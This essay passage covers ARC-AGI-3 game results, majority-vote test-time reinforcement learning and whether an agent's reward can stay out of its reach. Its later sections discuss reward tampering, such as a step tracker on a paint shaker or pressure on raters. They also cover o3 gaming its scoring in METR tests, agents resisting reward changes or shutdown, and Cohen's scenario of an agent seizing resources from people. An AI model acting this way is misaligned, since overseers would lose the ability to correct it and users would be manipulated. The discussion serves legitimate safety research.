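ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games built by the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures. The instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest explains only how to submit a move.

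In the game FT09, the screen shows coloured tiles, including a few small patterned ones. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the hidden rule is that each pattern specifies which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. A player has to discover that the patterns are instructions and that following them completes the level.

After each action, the agent receives the new screen, the available actions and its progress through the levels. It never receives its score, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In effect, the reward is 1 at the end of each level and 0 at every other step. A level change shows that the agent has met some condition, but the agent still has to work out which feature of the final screen mattered.

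The first level is an easy tutorial that a player can sometimes pass by luck. In the game ls20, random play completes it once in 355 attempts. Random play is much less likely to succeed on later levels, because the designers set a limit of one in 10,000 for random success.

### How scoring works

The score measures how few actions an agent needs compared with people meeting the game for the first time. For each level,

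level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the number taken by a typical person who completed the level. If h is 10, an agent that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A level that the agent doesn't finish scores 0, and the score for any one level has an upper limit slightly above 100%.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last has 5/15. An agent that completes only three levels can score at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%, however efficiently it plays.

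The foundation first set h by the second-best human player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck, so the foundation now uses the median player. This makes a full score easier to reach, but the change is far too small to explain the later rise in scores.

Ten members of the public tried each game in the set, and at least two of them finished all its levels. At launch, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

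| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The March figure comes from the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* report, the July figure from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The remaining figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the foundation's December results. Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup in November.

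The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and compresses it when it grows too long. Neither setup gives the model any information about the rules or the goal, so the 100% score is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can work both out. The standard score also depends on how well a model takes notes. OpenAI found the same effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the two memory settings turned on.

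### Rules written down instead of learned by a network

These agents learn a game from far less play than MuZero, which played 20 billion frames of each Atari game and stored what it learned in its network's parameters. In the ARC-AGI-3 game vc33, people need fewer than five actions for the first level and about 50 for the sixth, and the official test stops an agent after five times the human median number of actions. GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that the model described the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state and plan its moves.

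Zeng and colleagues made this process explicit in a system called Schema. A language model writes the game's mechanism as a computer program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and plans inside it. If a prediction fails, the model revises the program. Like AlphaZero, Schema plans with a simulator, but it writes the simulator itself during play. It scored 99% on the public games, but this is weaker evidence than the results in the table because the public games are easier, and Schema replayed its worst games with another model and kept the better score.

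The approach also works with a much smaller budget. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition entry that ran an open model on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tested its guesses with short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training its parameters on the test games.

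A written rule can also apply to positions the agent has never seen, whereas MuZero's model became unreliable outside the agent's own play. But the rule has to be correct, and *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) points out that several competing explanations can fit the same success. For example, if every tile in a level of FT09 has to be red, an agent might conclude that red is the goal colour and fail when the next level uses blue.

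### What the models already knew

Language models have read about thousands of video games, and their early mistakes show that they use this knowledge in new ones, just as a person who has played other games expects levels, obstacles and a way to win. The Decoder reports that models mistook ARC-AGI-3 games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong, and that GPT-5.5 interpreted the game ls20 as Breakout. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists mistaking a new game for a familiar one among three common causes of failure. Another is that a model sees correctly what an action does on the screen but cannot turn it into a general rule.

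The designers tried to keep such knowledge from helping. They required each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. As a check, they asked whether one program could solve two of the games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, which would probably mean the games were too similar. But a game can have an original mechanism and still follow the conventions of puzzle games, such as an opening level that teaches the player what to do.

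Missing rules may not have been the main obstacle for the early models. For *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of text-based games for testing whether models can discover rules, researchers rewrote the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five without being given the rules, although it had scored only 0.4% on the official test. The comparison is loose because the official games are harder, some of their logic is spatial and cannot be put into text exactly, and the official score also penalises extra actions. Still, it suggests that the model could infer rules and a goal from text before it could do so from coloured grids.

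The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees that perception was the limit. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers had built around a few other public games. The grids and controls were the same both times, so the model must have been able to read the screen. But in the game BP35, it scored 0% with or without the software. The foundation takes the difference between the two games as a sign that such software supplies human strategies that suit some games and not others.

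### Inferring a goal that somebody else fixed

The foundation lists goal-setting among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, and defines it as identifying "interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions". But the test rewards something narrower. An agent that found an interesting pattern in FT09 and spent its actions making more of it would score 0, because it has to find the one condition that a designer wrote into the game's code. The level counter is therefore an externally fixed reward in the same sense as a win in chess.

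The designers also made sure players could find this condition. They tested each game on people, watched recordings to see where players got stuck, and sent games back for changes if too few people finished them. Goal inference works here because the goal exists, somebody built the first level to reveal it, and the game confirms a correct guess at once. Little of this is true for the health assistant that has to weigh sleep against heart rate. It could make a reasonable guess about what its user wants, but it would get no automatic signal when the guess was right.

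Results on ARC-AGI-3 therefore weaken the closed-rules objection to the argument from games further than MuZero did. A program can now work out the dynamics of a new game in dozens of actions, whereas MuZero needed an enormous amount of practice. The evidence about reward is more limited, because the agents were given no description of the goal but still relied on a procedure that detected when they had reached it. The human standard is also lower than in Go, since the agents are compared with the median player on puzzles that members of the public can finish in about 20 minutes.

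### Letting a model's answers vote

The models that play these games had already learned to reason, partly through reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. According to the foundation's report, current reasoning models can automate work in a field only if they have enough knowledge of it and the field has an exact measure of correctness. Several groups have tried to do without that measure.

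In *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, Zuo and colleagues gave language models questions without answers. For each question, the model produces N solutions, which end in the answers a₁, …, a_N. The most common answer, y\*, serves as a stand-in for the correct one. *TTVS* (2026), a later variant, writes the reward for each solution as

rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = y\*, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets 12 four times, 15 twice, and 9 and 20 once each. The four solutions that reached 12 earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely, as it would if 12 had come from an answer key.

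This can work because correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer, while mistakes produce many different ones. It suits competition mathematics especially well. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two unrelated mistakes will rarely agree. Holding a vote among eight essays would be much harder.

Zuo and colleagues used TTRL to roughly triple the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on the 2024 AIME, from about 13% to 40%. They report that TTRL did nearly as well as training on the same questions with the correct answers. In both cases the model trained on the test questions, so the 40% measures improvement on those questions, not how well the model would do on a new exam.

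A model's own confidence is another possible source of reward. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each candidate a probability. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) defines its confidence at one position as

C = −(1/k) · Σ log P(j)

where the sum covers the k most likely tokens. If k is 2 and the model gives both candidates 50%, C is about 0.7. If it gives them 98% and 1%, C is about 2.3. Confidence is high when the runners-up have almost no probability. This measure says nothing about whether the favoured token is right, so a reward based on it pays equally for a confident truth and a confident mistake.

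### When the majority is wrong

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ways the vote can go wrong. The model's most common answer may be incorrect, or the sample may by chance favour a different answer. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a vote among five solutions picks the wrong answer about 32% of the time, and a vote among 21 about 17% of the time. More samples reduce this second kind of error, but when the model's most common answer is wrong, they make the vote more likely to pick it.

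When a model's most common answer is wrong, training makes it more common. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the correct answer 30%, and various others 25%. If each round of training doubled the relative weight of the most common answer, the wrong answer would rise to 62% after one round and 77% after two, while the correct one would fall to 21% and then 13%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle and calls the wrong answer "false-popular".

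A model could also earn the full reward by answering 1 to every question, since its solutions would always agree. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that rewarding a model for agreement among its own solutions raised accuracy at first, but that accuracy collapsed in long training runs because the model had learned to earn the reward without solving the problems.

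MuZero also trains partly on its own output, but real game results correct predictions that are consistently wrong, whereas a model trained only on its own votes gets no such correction.

### New ability or sharper answers

If the sample is large, the average reward for a question is the probability of the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The easiest way to increase the reward is to give that answer every time, which researchers call sharpening.

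Sharpening alone can produce a large gain. For example, a model might take a test with two questions. It answers the first correctly 40% of the time, and its wrong answers there are scattered. The second is the question above, where it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and a common mistake 45% of the time. Its average accuracy is 35%. Complete sharpening takes it to 100% on the first question and 0% on the second, for an average of 50%. Sampling the original model many times and taking its most common answer to each question would also give 50%, without any training.

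The better test, then, is whether a trained model beats the majority vote of the model it started from. Zuo and colleagues report that TTRL can do this, so sharpening each question separately cannot be the whole explanation. One possible reason is that the same network answers every question. Training on questions where the majority is right may improve a method that the model also needs where the majority is wrong, and the later votes then improve too. Rewards can also be partly right when the vote is wrong. If two of eight solutions share a wrong answer and the other six all give different answers, at most one of those six is correct. The other five or more are mistakes, and training correctly discourages them by giving them no reward.

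Later studies give reasons to expect smaller gains on harder problems. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the most frequent answer is not always correct, especially on complex reasoning tasks, and that the vote discards all the information in the minority answers. For the second question above, someone with an answer key would find a correct solution among five attempts 83% of the time before sharpening, but never afterward.

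Premise 2 of the argument from games says that rewarding wins sets no ceiling on skill, because a win does not depend on anybody's opinion. A reward based on a vote among the model's own attempts does depend on opinion, but on the model's prevailing opinion instead of that of human experts. An original solution is rare among those attempts at first, so it receives a reward of 0 even if it is correct. In Go, a strange move is rewarded if it wins the game.

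One remedy is to bring back an outside check. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives more weight to solutions that a tool has verified, for instance by running code, so a correct minority answer can win the vote. The tool doesn't need the answer key, and the reward no longer depends only on the model's own answers. For calculations, this comes close to an externally fixed reward, but the check is available for the same kinds of problem that already had such a reward.

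### Learning from consequences without a reward

Unlike a model answering mathematics questions, an agent that books flights or shops online gets feedback from the website as it acts. But it rarely gets a reward, because a page may accept a form without indicating whether the details were right. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language-model agents without rewards, using these responses and examples of expert behaviour.

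The method starts with a recording of an expert doing a task. At each step, the agent also tries some actions of its own and records what happens. Zhang and colleagues used these records in two ways. In *implicit world modelling*, the agent learns to predict the next state from the current state and an action, before or alongside learning to imitate the expert. In *self-reflection*, the agent compares the result of the expert's action with the results of its own, writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better, and trains on the explanation and the expert's action.

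Suppose an agent must buy a blue shirt for under $20, and the expert chooses one for $18. The agent tries a $35 shirt instead and sees the price on the next page. From this it can learn what clicking on an item does and that the expert's choice stayed within the budget. An agent that only imitated the expert would see which item to click but not what was wrong with the alternatives.

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods in eight environments, including websites and simulated household tasks. Agents trained with these methods consistently did better than agents trained only to imitate, and they handled tasks that differed from the training examples better. Where a reward was available, reinforcement learning that started from these agents tended to reach a higher level of performance.

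The agent learns the dynamics from the consequences of its actions, and its goal from the instructions and the expert's choices. This division resembles that in Plan2Explore, which learned how a simulated body moved before anyone gave it a task. Self-reflection even assumes that the expert chose well, so an agent that tried a cheaper and better shirt than the expert's would still have to explain why the expert was right. An agent trained this way can become more reliable than one that merely copies, but it needs some other measure of success to discover that it has improved on the expert's choice.

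## Whether a reward can stay fixed and out of the agent's reach

To surpass its teachers, an agent needs a measure of success that does not depend on their opinions. In Go, the final count is such a measure, and players cannot interfere with it. Researchers disagree about whether a reward outside games could be equally secure. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from real-world measurements, while other researchers think such agents would learn to control the measurements.

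### Why no move can change the count in Go

A Go player can place a stone or pass. When the game ends, the software counts stones and surrounded points in the same way whatever the players did. The reward is

r = R(s)

where s is the final position and R is the scoring rule. Moves change s, but R is not part of s, so no sequence of moves can alter it. A superhuman player has no more power over R than a beginner does. DeepMind did not have to build this protection into MuZero, because the list of legal moves already provided it. The security of the reward is therefore a feature of a closed game, just as complete rules are.

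A reward is fixed if the procedure for computing it stays the same, even when the reward for a given performance changes. In video compression, the same result could earn MuZero +1 early in training and −1 later, once its average had improved, but MuZero could not change how the system compared the result with that average. A procedure the agent cannot alter can still reward the wrong thing, as happened in Tennis and Q*bert, where no agent changed the scoring code.

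The code that scores a game of Go lies outside the game, so a player's moves can't change it. By contrast, a health assistant rewarded for its user's daily steps gets its reward through parts of the world it acts in. The user wants to be fit, a wrist tracker counts movements, and a server sends the count to the assistant. If the assistant can send messages, place orders and run software, it might affect the user, the tracker or the server.

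### A reward assembled from measurements

Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the consequences of an agent's actions instead of an expert's advance judgment. They call such rewards grounded and count some human reports among them. A recipe gets a grounded reward when a user eats the cake and says it was tasty, but not when an expert reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will be tasty.

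They mention an argument that maximising even one such signal in a complex world might produce broad intelligence, because a simple goal can require many skills. But an agent that maximised profit or step counts would not do whatever its user asked. They therefore suggest a second neural network, which takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and returns the reward. If the user wanted to get fitter, this network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, then adjust the combination based on the user's later feedback.

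The chapter gives no formula, but a simple version would be a weighted sum:

r = w₁·(change in steps) + w₂·(change in sleep) + w₃·(fall in resting heart rate)

Suppose the weights on steps, sleep and heart rate start at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, with all three measurements on a common scale. A plan that adds 3 units of steps, reduces sleep by 2 units and leaves heart rate unchanged earns a reward of 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4. The user then complains of tiredness, and the network shifts the weights to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The same plan now earns 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, so the assistant has to find another.

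Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels. The agent learns from plentiful measurements at the lower level, while occasional user feedback corrects the reward at the upper level. Nobody has to decide in advance how much sleep to give up for a lower heart rate, because the user can correct the balance later by saying they are unhappy with the results.

A reward that users can change through their feedback keeps much of what made the reward in Go useful. A patient can tell whether a headache has gone without knowing any medicine, just as scoring a game of Go takes no skill at playing it. Feedback works less well for consequences that users cannot notice, such as a slightly higher risk of heart disease in twenty years. The reward is also no longer fixed, since users are supposed to change it, and the agent can affect it by influencing those users.

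Silver and Sutton expect that people could often correct a bad reward by trial and error. For example, if an agent were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They accept that this does not guarantee perfect alignment, that autonomous agents leave people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that agents that do not think in human terms may be harder to interpret.

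### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of reinforcement learning agents, agrees that future AI may resemble MuZero more than a language model. But Byrnes (2025) argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the proposed reward would make such an agent dangerous.

Byrnes's most concrete objection is that an agent can raise a measurement without producing what it is meant to measure. An agent rewarded for steps counted by a wearable tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for a Spanish exam result five years away could bribe or threaten the examiner, and one rewarded for user feedback could pressure people into giving good ratings. Byrnes pictures the second network choosing among reward functions with a hundred adjustable weights and calls the set a "100-dimensional snake pit" because he expects every choice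 to be unsafe. His examples make this plausible for single measurements but do not prove it for every combination.

A further objection is that the agent judges plans by its learned value function, which may differ from the real reward in situations it has never encountered. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would register the drug as good, but the person has learned to value staying free of addiction and acts on that instead. Some people go further and take medicine that blocks the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward function. From the designer's point of view, the agent has escaped the reward function's control.

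MuZero has the same structure, because the real reward affects its choices only through training. Hamrick and colleagues found that its value estimates are poor in unfamiliar positions, and an original plan is likely to lead to such positions.

In most games this does little lasting harm, because MuZero plays the bad plan, loses and learns from the result. Byrnes still objects that some plans prevent this correction. If an agent copies itself to another computer or edits its reward function, a low reward may come too late. Developers now test an agent, switch it off if it misbehaves, and change the reward. Byrnes thinks this will keep working for some time, but not with an agent that plans well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle.

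The Atari experiments with learned rewards partly support both sides. Agents exploited frozen rewards, as Byrnes would expect, and continued human feedback corrected the problem, as Silver and Sutton would expect. But those agents could affect the annotator only through clips of their play, so the experiments did not test an agent that could resist correction.

The disagreement is therefore about whether correction still works when the agent can anticipate it. Silver and Sutton compare correction to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games them. That works among people partly because an employee usually cannot stop an employer from changing a target. Byrnes has no experiment showing that an agent would succeed in stopping its developers, but he assumes only the planning ability that Silver and Sutton hope to create.

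One possible remedy is to reward only short-term results. An assistant that cares only about the next hour has little reason to spend years acquiring money and influence. Byrnes notes that this remedy would also sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton consider a main advantage of their approach. He points to MONA, a method from other DeepMind researchers. The MONA paper treats effective strategies that people do not understand as something to avoid, while Silver and Sutton want agents to discover them.

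### What Silver and Sutton have said since

Silver had discussed the paperclip problem on a DeepMind podcast shortly before Byrnes wrote. In the passage Byrnes reproduces, Silver suggests that an agent with the overall goal of supporting human well-being could notice signs of distress and change what it was optimising. He adds that he does not claim to have the answers and that making this safe will take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that signs of distress and happiness are measurements too, so an agent could manipulate them.

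Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, where the two continued the exchange. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton gives his general view of reward, saying that in reinforcement learning "the right thing to do is the thing that gets you reward". This gives an agent a standard for checking its beliefs, and he thinks language models lack one. Byrnes, however, worries about actions that get reward but are wrong by the standards of the people who set it. Sutton's definition describes success for the agent and does not help those people choose a reward.

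Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is now pursuing the approach. Silver wants to build "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to a person familiar with his thinking cited by Kahn (2026) in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. Two of the company's investors, Huang and Lin, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it will use no pre-training and no human data, and that the agent will learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, announced in April that it was also investing. The fund offers the start-ups it backs access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. In September Kahn reported that Junhyuk Oh, who had worked on DiscoRL, will run reinforcement learning at the company.

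People who build the world an agent learns in can also put the reward out of its reach, as in Go. This protection lasts only while the agent stays in that world, and an agent meant to design medicines or materials will eventually have to affect the real world. Training without human data also removes a possible source of restraint. Byrnes thinks today's language models mostly behave decently because they learned to imitate people, and an agent trained only on consequences would not acquire human norms that way.

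### Two explanations for the same reward

An agent might also come to control its reward simply by learning accurately where the reward comes from. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue this in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* with the example of a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how well things are going in the world. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

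The agent can explain its rewards in two ways. Either the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera sees. As long as nothing blocks the camera, both explanations predict the same data, and so the data cannot change their relative probability:

P(box | data) / P(camera | data) = P(box) / P(camera)

An agent that began by giving the box explanation 90% and the camera explanation 10% would still do so after a million rewards.

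The agent could find out more by holding a card with the number 1 in front of the camera. Suppose the box usually shows 0.8, the agent receives one reward a day, and it expects to run for another 1,000 days. At worst, the test loses one day's reward of 0.8. If the camera explanation is right, the card adds 0.2 to the reward on each remaining day, or about 200 in total. At a 10% probability, the expected gain is about 20, so the test is worth trying. It will succeed, because the agent does receive the number the camera sees. More generally, the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied people, and Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute that".

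In a follow-up essay, Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, counts six assumptions behind the conclusion. Applied to MuZero, they give mixed results:

1. **The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person.** MuZero does not, at least about its reward. Its input is a board or a screen, which contains no information about the computer that calculates the score.
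2. **The agent weighs what it could learn from an experiment against the cost.** MuZero explores at random, without calculating what an experiment would be worth.
3. **The agent has no strong bias towards the explanation that people intended.** This fits MuZero. Training compares its predictions with the numbers it received, and nothing in the loss favours one explanation of those numbers over another.
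4. **Testing the explanations costs little.** One lost game among millions would cost MuZero almost nothing, but Go offers no such test, because no move can produce a reward of +1 without a win.
5. **An agent with enough possible actions can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out.** In Go, a theoretical argument does rule out interference, since moves affect only the board.
6. **An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.** The contest here is for control of the reward, and people are the weaker side. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* compares it to playing Go against AlphaGo.

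The comparison with Go makes the argument from games part of the case for danger, because if superhuman skill carries over from games to the world, it should also carry over to contests with people. But MuZero became strong by playing millions of games, each from a fresh start, and a contest over a real reward may allow no practice. An agent would then have to prepare in a simulation or rely on skills learned elsewhere.

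MuZero can't tamper with its reward, largely because it has little to investigate in Go and nothing useful to try. MuZero's successors can handle more actions and hidden information. The protection a closed game provides weakens as such programs move further beyond closed games, so an agent that fully answered the closed-rules objection would need some other safeguard for its reward.

Cohen and colleagues argue that once an agent controls its reward, it can still make that control slightly more certain by using more resources to guard it. Even an agent receiving the maximum reward has this incentive, since raising the chance of keeping that reward from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the expected total. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, they conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for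 growing food. This conclusion requires an agent that plans far ahead and pursues tiny gains at any scale, so it is less secure than the claim that an agent might interfere with its reward. In his essay, Cohen puts the probability of an existential catastrophe above 35%, a figure that depends on the credence he assigns to each assumption.

The paper also discusses possible remedies and concerns about them. One is to have the agent imitate people, which removes the incentive but also makes the agent much less likely to surpass them. Another is myopia, or planning only for the near future. An earlier paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), combines myopia with physical isolation, creating a setting resembling the closed world of a game. The agent works with a human operator in a sealed room, tries to maximize only its reward in the current episode, and can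 earn no more reward in that episode if the door opens.

Language-model agents already have access to some of the systems that score them. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited or interfered with the scoring in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% on a larger set of software tasks. METR thought the difference was probably because the model could see the full scoring code in the research tasks. These results confirm that a capable model will sometimes game a test within its reach, but not that it will seek control of its reward over the long term. In a comment on his post, Byrnes predicted that companies would soon correct o3's dishonesty with existing methods, because it was easy to identify and train against.

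### Planning with the current reward function

Tom Everitt and colleagues distinguish between an agent that exploits a badly written reward function and one that changes the function. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a design in which the agent judges its future by its current reward function, which removes the incentive to change it.

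An ordinary agent looks for the plan with the highest total of

R₁(s₁) + R₂(s₂) + R₃(s₃) + …

where Rₖ is whatever reward function will be in force at step k. Everitt and colleagues' agent uses today's function, R₀, for every step:

R₀(s₁) + R₀(s₂) + R₀(s₃) + …

Suppose a factory robot earns 1 point for each part it assembles correctly and can assemble ten an hour. It could spend the time needed for one part on changing a setting, after which each part would earn 1,000 points. If the robot counts the points it would actually receive, changing the setting yields 9 × 1,000 = 9,000 points in that hour instead of 10. If it scores the same plan with its current reward function, the plan yields 9 points, because the robot assembles one part fewer. A robot that uses its current reward function therefore leaves the setting alone, for much the same reason that Byrnes's drug-avoider stays away from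 the drug.

The same reasoning can make an agent resist legitimate changes. If the owners want the robot to start painting parts, they will give it a new reward function. The robot would then assemble fewer parts, which is a bad outcome under its current reward function, so it has a reason to resist the change. Such resistance would be a serious defect in Silver and Sutton's plan, which depends on users changing the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, analyse a variant that avoids this problem. The agent plans as if it will always follow its current reward function, so it has no incentive to stop its owners from changing it.

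Neither version stops an agent from falsifying the reward function's input. With the tracker on the paint shaker, the function still gives one point per counted step, even though the user isn't taking any. The proposed remedy is to apply the function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the raw measurement. The agent correctly believes that the user is not walking, so the false count adds no reward. This requires a way to identify which of the agent's beliefs are about whether the user is walking.

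MuZero does not have these protections. Its training moves predicted rewards towards the rewards it receives, whatever caused them. If one of its actions happened to change the scoring code and larger rewards followed, the dynamics function would learn to predict larger rewards after that action. The search would then choose the action more often, even if MuZero's model did not represent the change to the code.

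### Whether trained agents aim at reward

Some researchers reject the assumption that a trained agent wants reward. Alex Turner argued in 2022, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward is better understood as a signal that strengthens whatever behaviour led to it. A dog that gets a biscuit for sitting may form a habit of sitting without planning to get control of the biscuit tin. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, but many people use contraception because they acquired desires for things like sex and companionship instead.

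If this is right, the camera in Cohen and colleagues' example may never matter to the agent. An agent trained to keep the number on the box high might come to care about the box, or some activity that usually raised the number. The Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* covers both whether reward is the target and the comparison with evolution.

MuZero partly fits each view. Its search looks for high totals of predicted reward and value, so it is more than a collection of habits. But it maximises these predictions rather than the reward itself. If DeepMind reversed the scoring of chess and left a trained MuZero's network unchanged, the program would still try to checkmate its opponent, and its play would change only if training resumed.

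An agent that stops learning keeps whatever goals its training produced, even if they no longer match the reward. The agents that Silver and Sutton describe would learn throughout their lives, and each new reward would adjust their predictions towards the signal they actually receive. If such an agent ever interfered with its reward by accident, training would strengthen the behaviour. It could avoid this by recognising the danger and staying away, as a person avoids a drug, but it would then be acting to stop training from changing its goals.

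The argument that agents need not aim at reward weakens Cohen and colleagues' prediction, but it doesn't make the agent safe. Byrnes sees an agent that pursues something other than its reward as another way for the design to fail, because the designers chose only the reward. They would need to know what the agent had learned to pursue, and MuZero's internal states make that hard to find out.

### No fixed meaning in the hidden state

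AlphaZero searches through board positions that people can read. A programmer who wanted it to protect its queen could write a function that checks each imagined board and subtracts 0.1 if the queen is missing. MuZero's imagined positions are lists of numbers, and its designers cannot say in advance which numbers represent the queen, or whether any do.

Training does not favour any particular arrangement of these numbers. Let M be a reversible rearrangement of the hidden state, such as swapping two entries. One could replace MuZero's functions with

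h′(o) = M·h(o)

g′(s, a) = M·g(M⁻¹·s, a)

f′(s) = f(M⁻¹·s)

where M⁻¹ reverses the swap and g stands for the next hidden state only. If the predicted rewards are adjusted in the same way, the new network makes exactly the same predictions as the old one and plays the same moves. Suppose the first entry tracks the distance to a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man and the second tracks the pellets that remain. After the swap, a penalty that a designer attached to the first entry would depend on the pellets. Two training runs could differ in this way, and in practice information is probably spread over many entries, whose meaning can shift as training goes on.

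The information may also be missing, because MuZero is not trained to keep what its predictions do not need. If a delivery robot were rewarded only for delivering parcels, and knocking over a glass never affected its deliveries, its hidden state would not need to record the glass. A designer who later wanted to penalise broken glasses might be unable to calculate the penalty from the imagined future, because the model might represent the room the same way whether the glass was whole or broken.

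Everitt and colleagues' design faces the same obstacle. Their agent has to apply its current reward function to imagined future states, so the encoding of states must stay compatible with that function. One could freeze MuZero's reward predictor, but the hidden states it takes as input would change as the rest of the network learned. Freezing the whole network would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from learning.

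Designers could instead calculate the penalty from real observations and train MuZero to predict it, which forces the hidden state to keep the relevant information, but then the agent has an incentive to keep broken glass out of the camera's view. They could also train a decoder, but Guei and colleagues' decoders failed to reproduce the ball in Breakout and did worse on unfamiliar positions, where a safeguard would matter most. Models that people can read are more useful here, because a program of the kind that Schema writes could contain a variable for the glass, though someone would still have to check that the variable tracked a real glass.

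In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes again discusses the difficulty of writing rewards, stressing that reward functions consist of code, not natural language. Designers could state the aim in words if a language model acted as the judge, as Llama 2 did for NetHack. Byrnes argues that putting a learned judge inside the reward function changes how the agent games the reward without preventing it, because the agent can look for situations that the judge misreads.

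Byrnes thinks the human brain may handle the problem differently. In a footnote to his reply to Silver and Sutton, he suggests that the brain's rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking, not only on what they do or observe. A comparable reward for an artificial agent might penalise it for planning to deceive someone, even before it acted on the plan. The reward function would then have to detect deception in the agent's hidden states and keep detecting it as the agent learned. Byrnes says nobody yet knows how the brain does this, and MuZero's training does nothing to make it possible.
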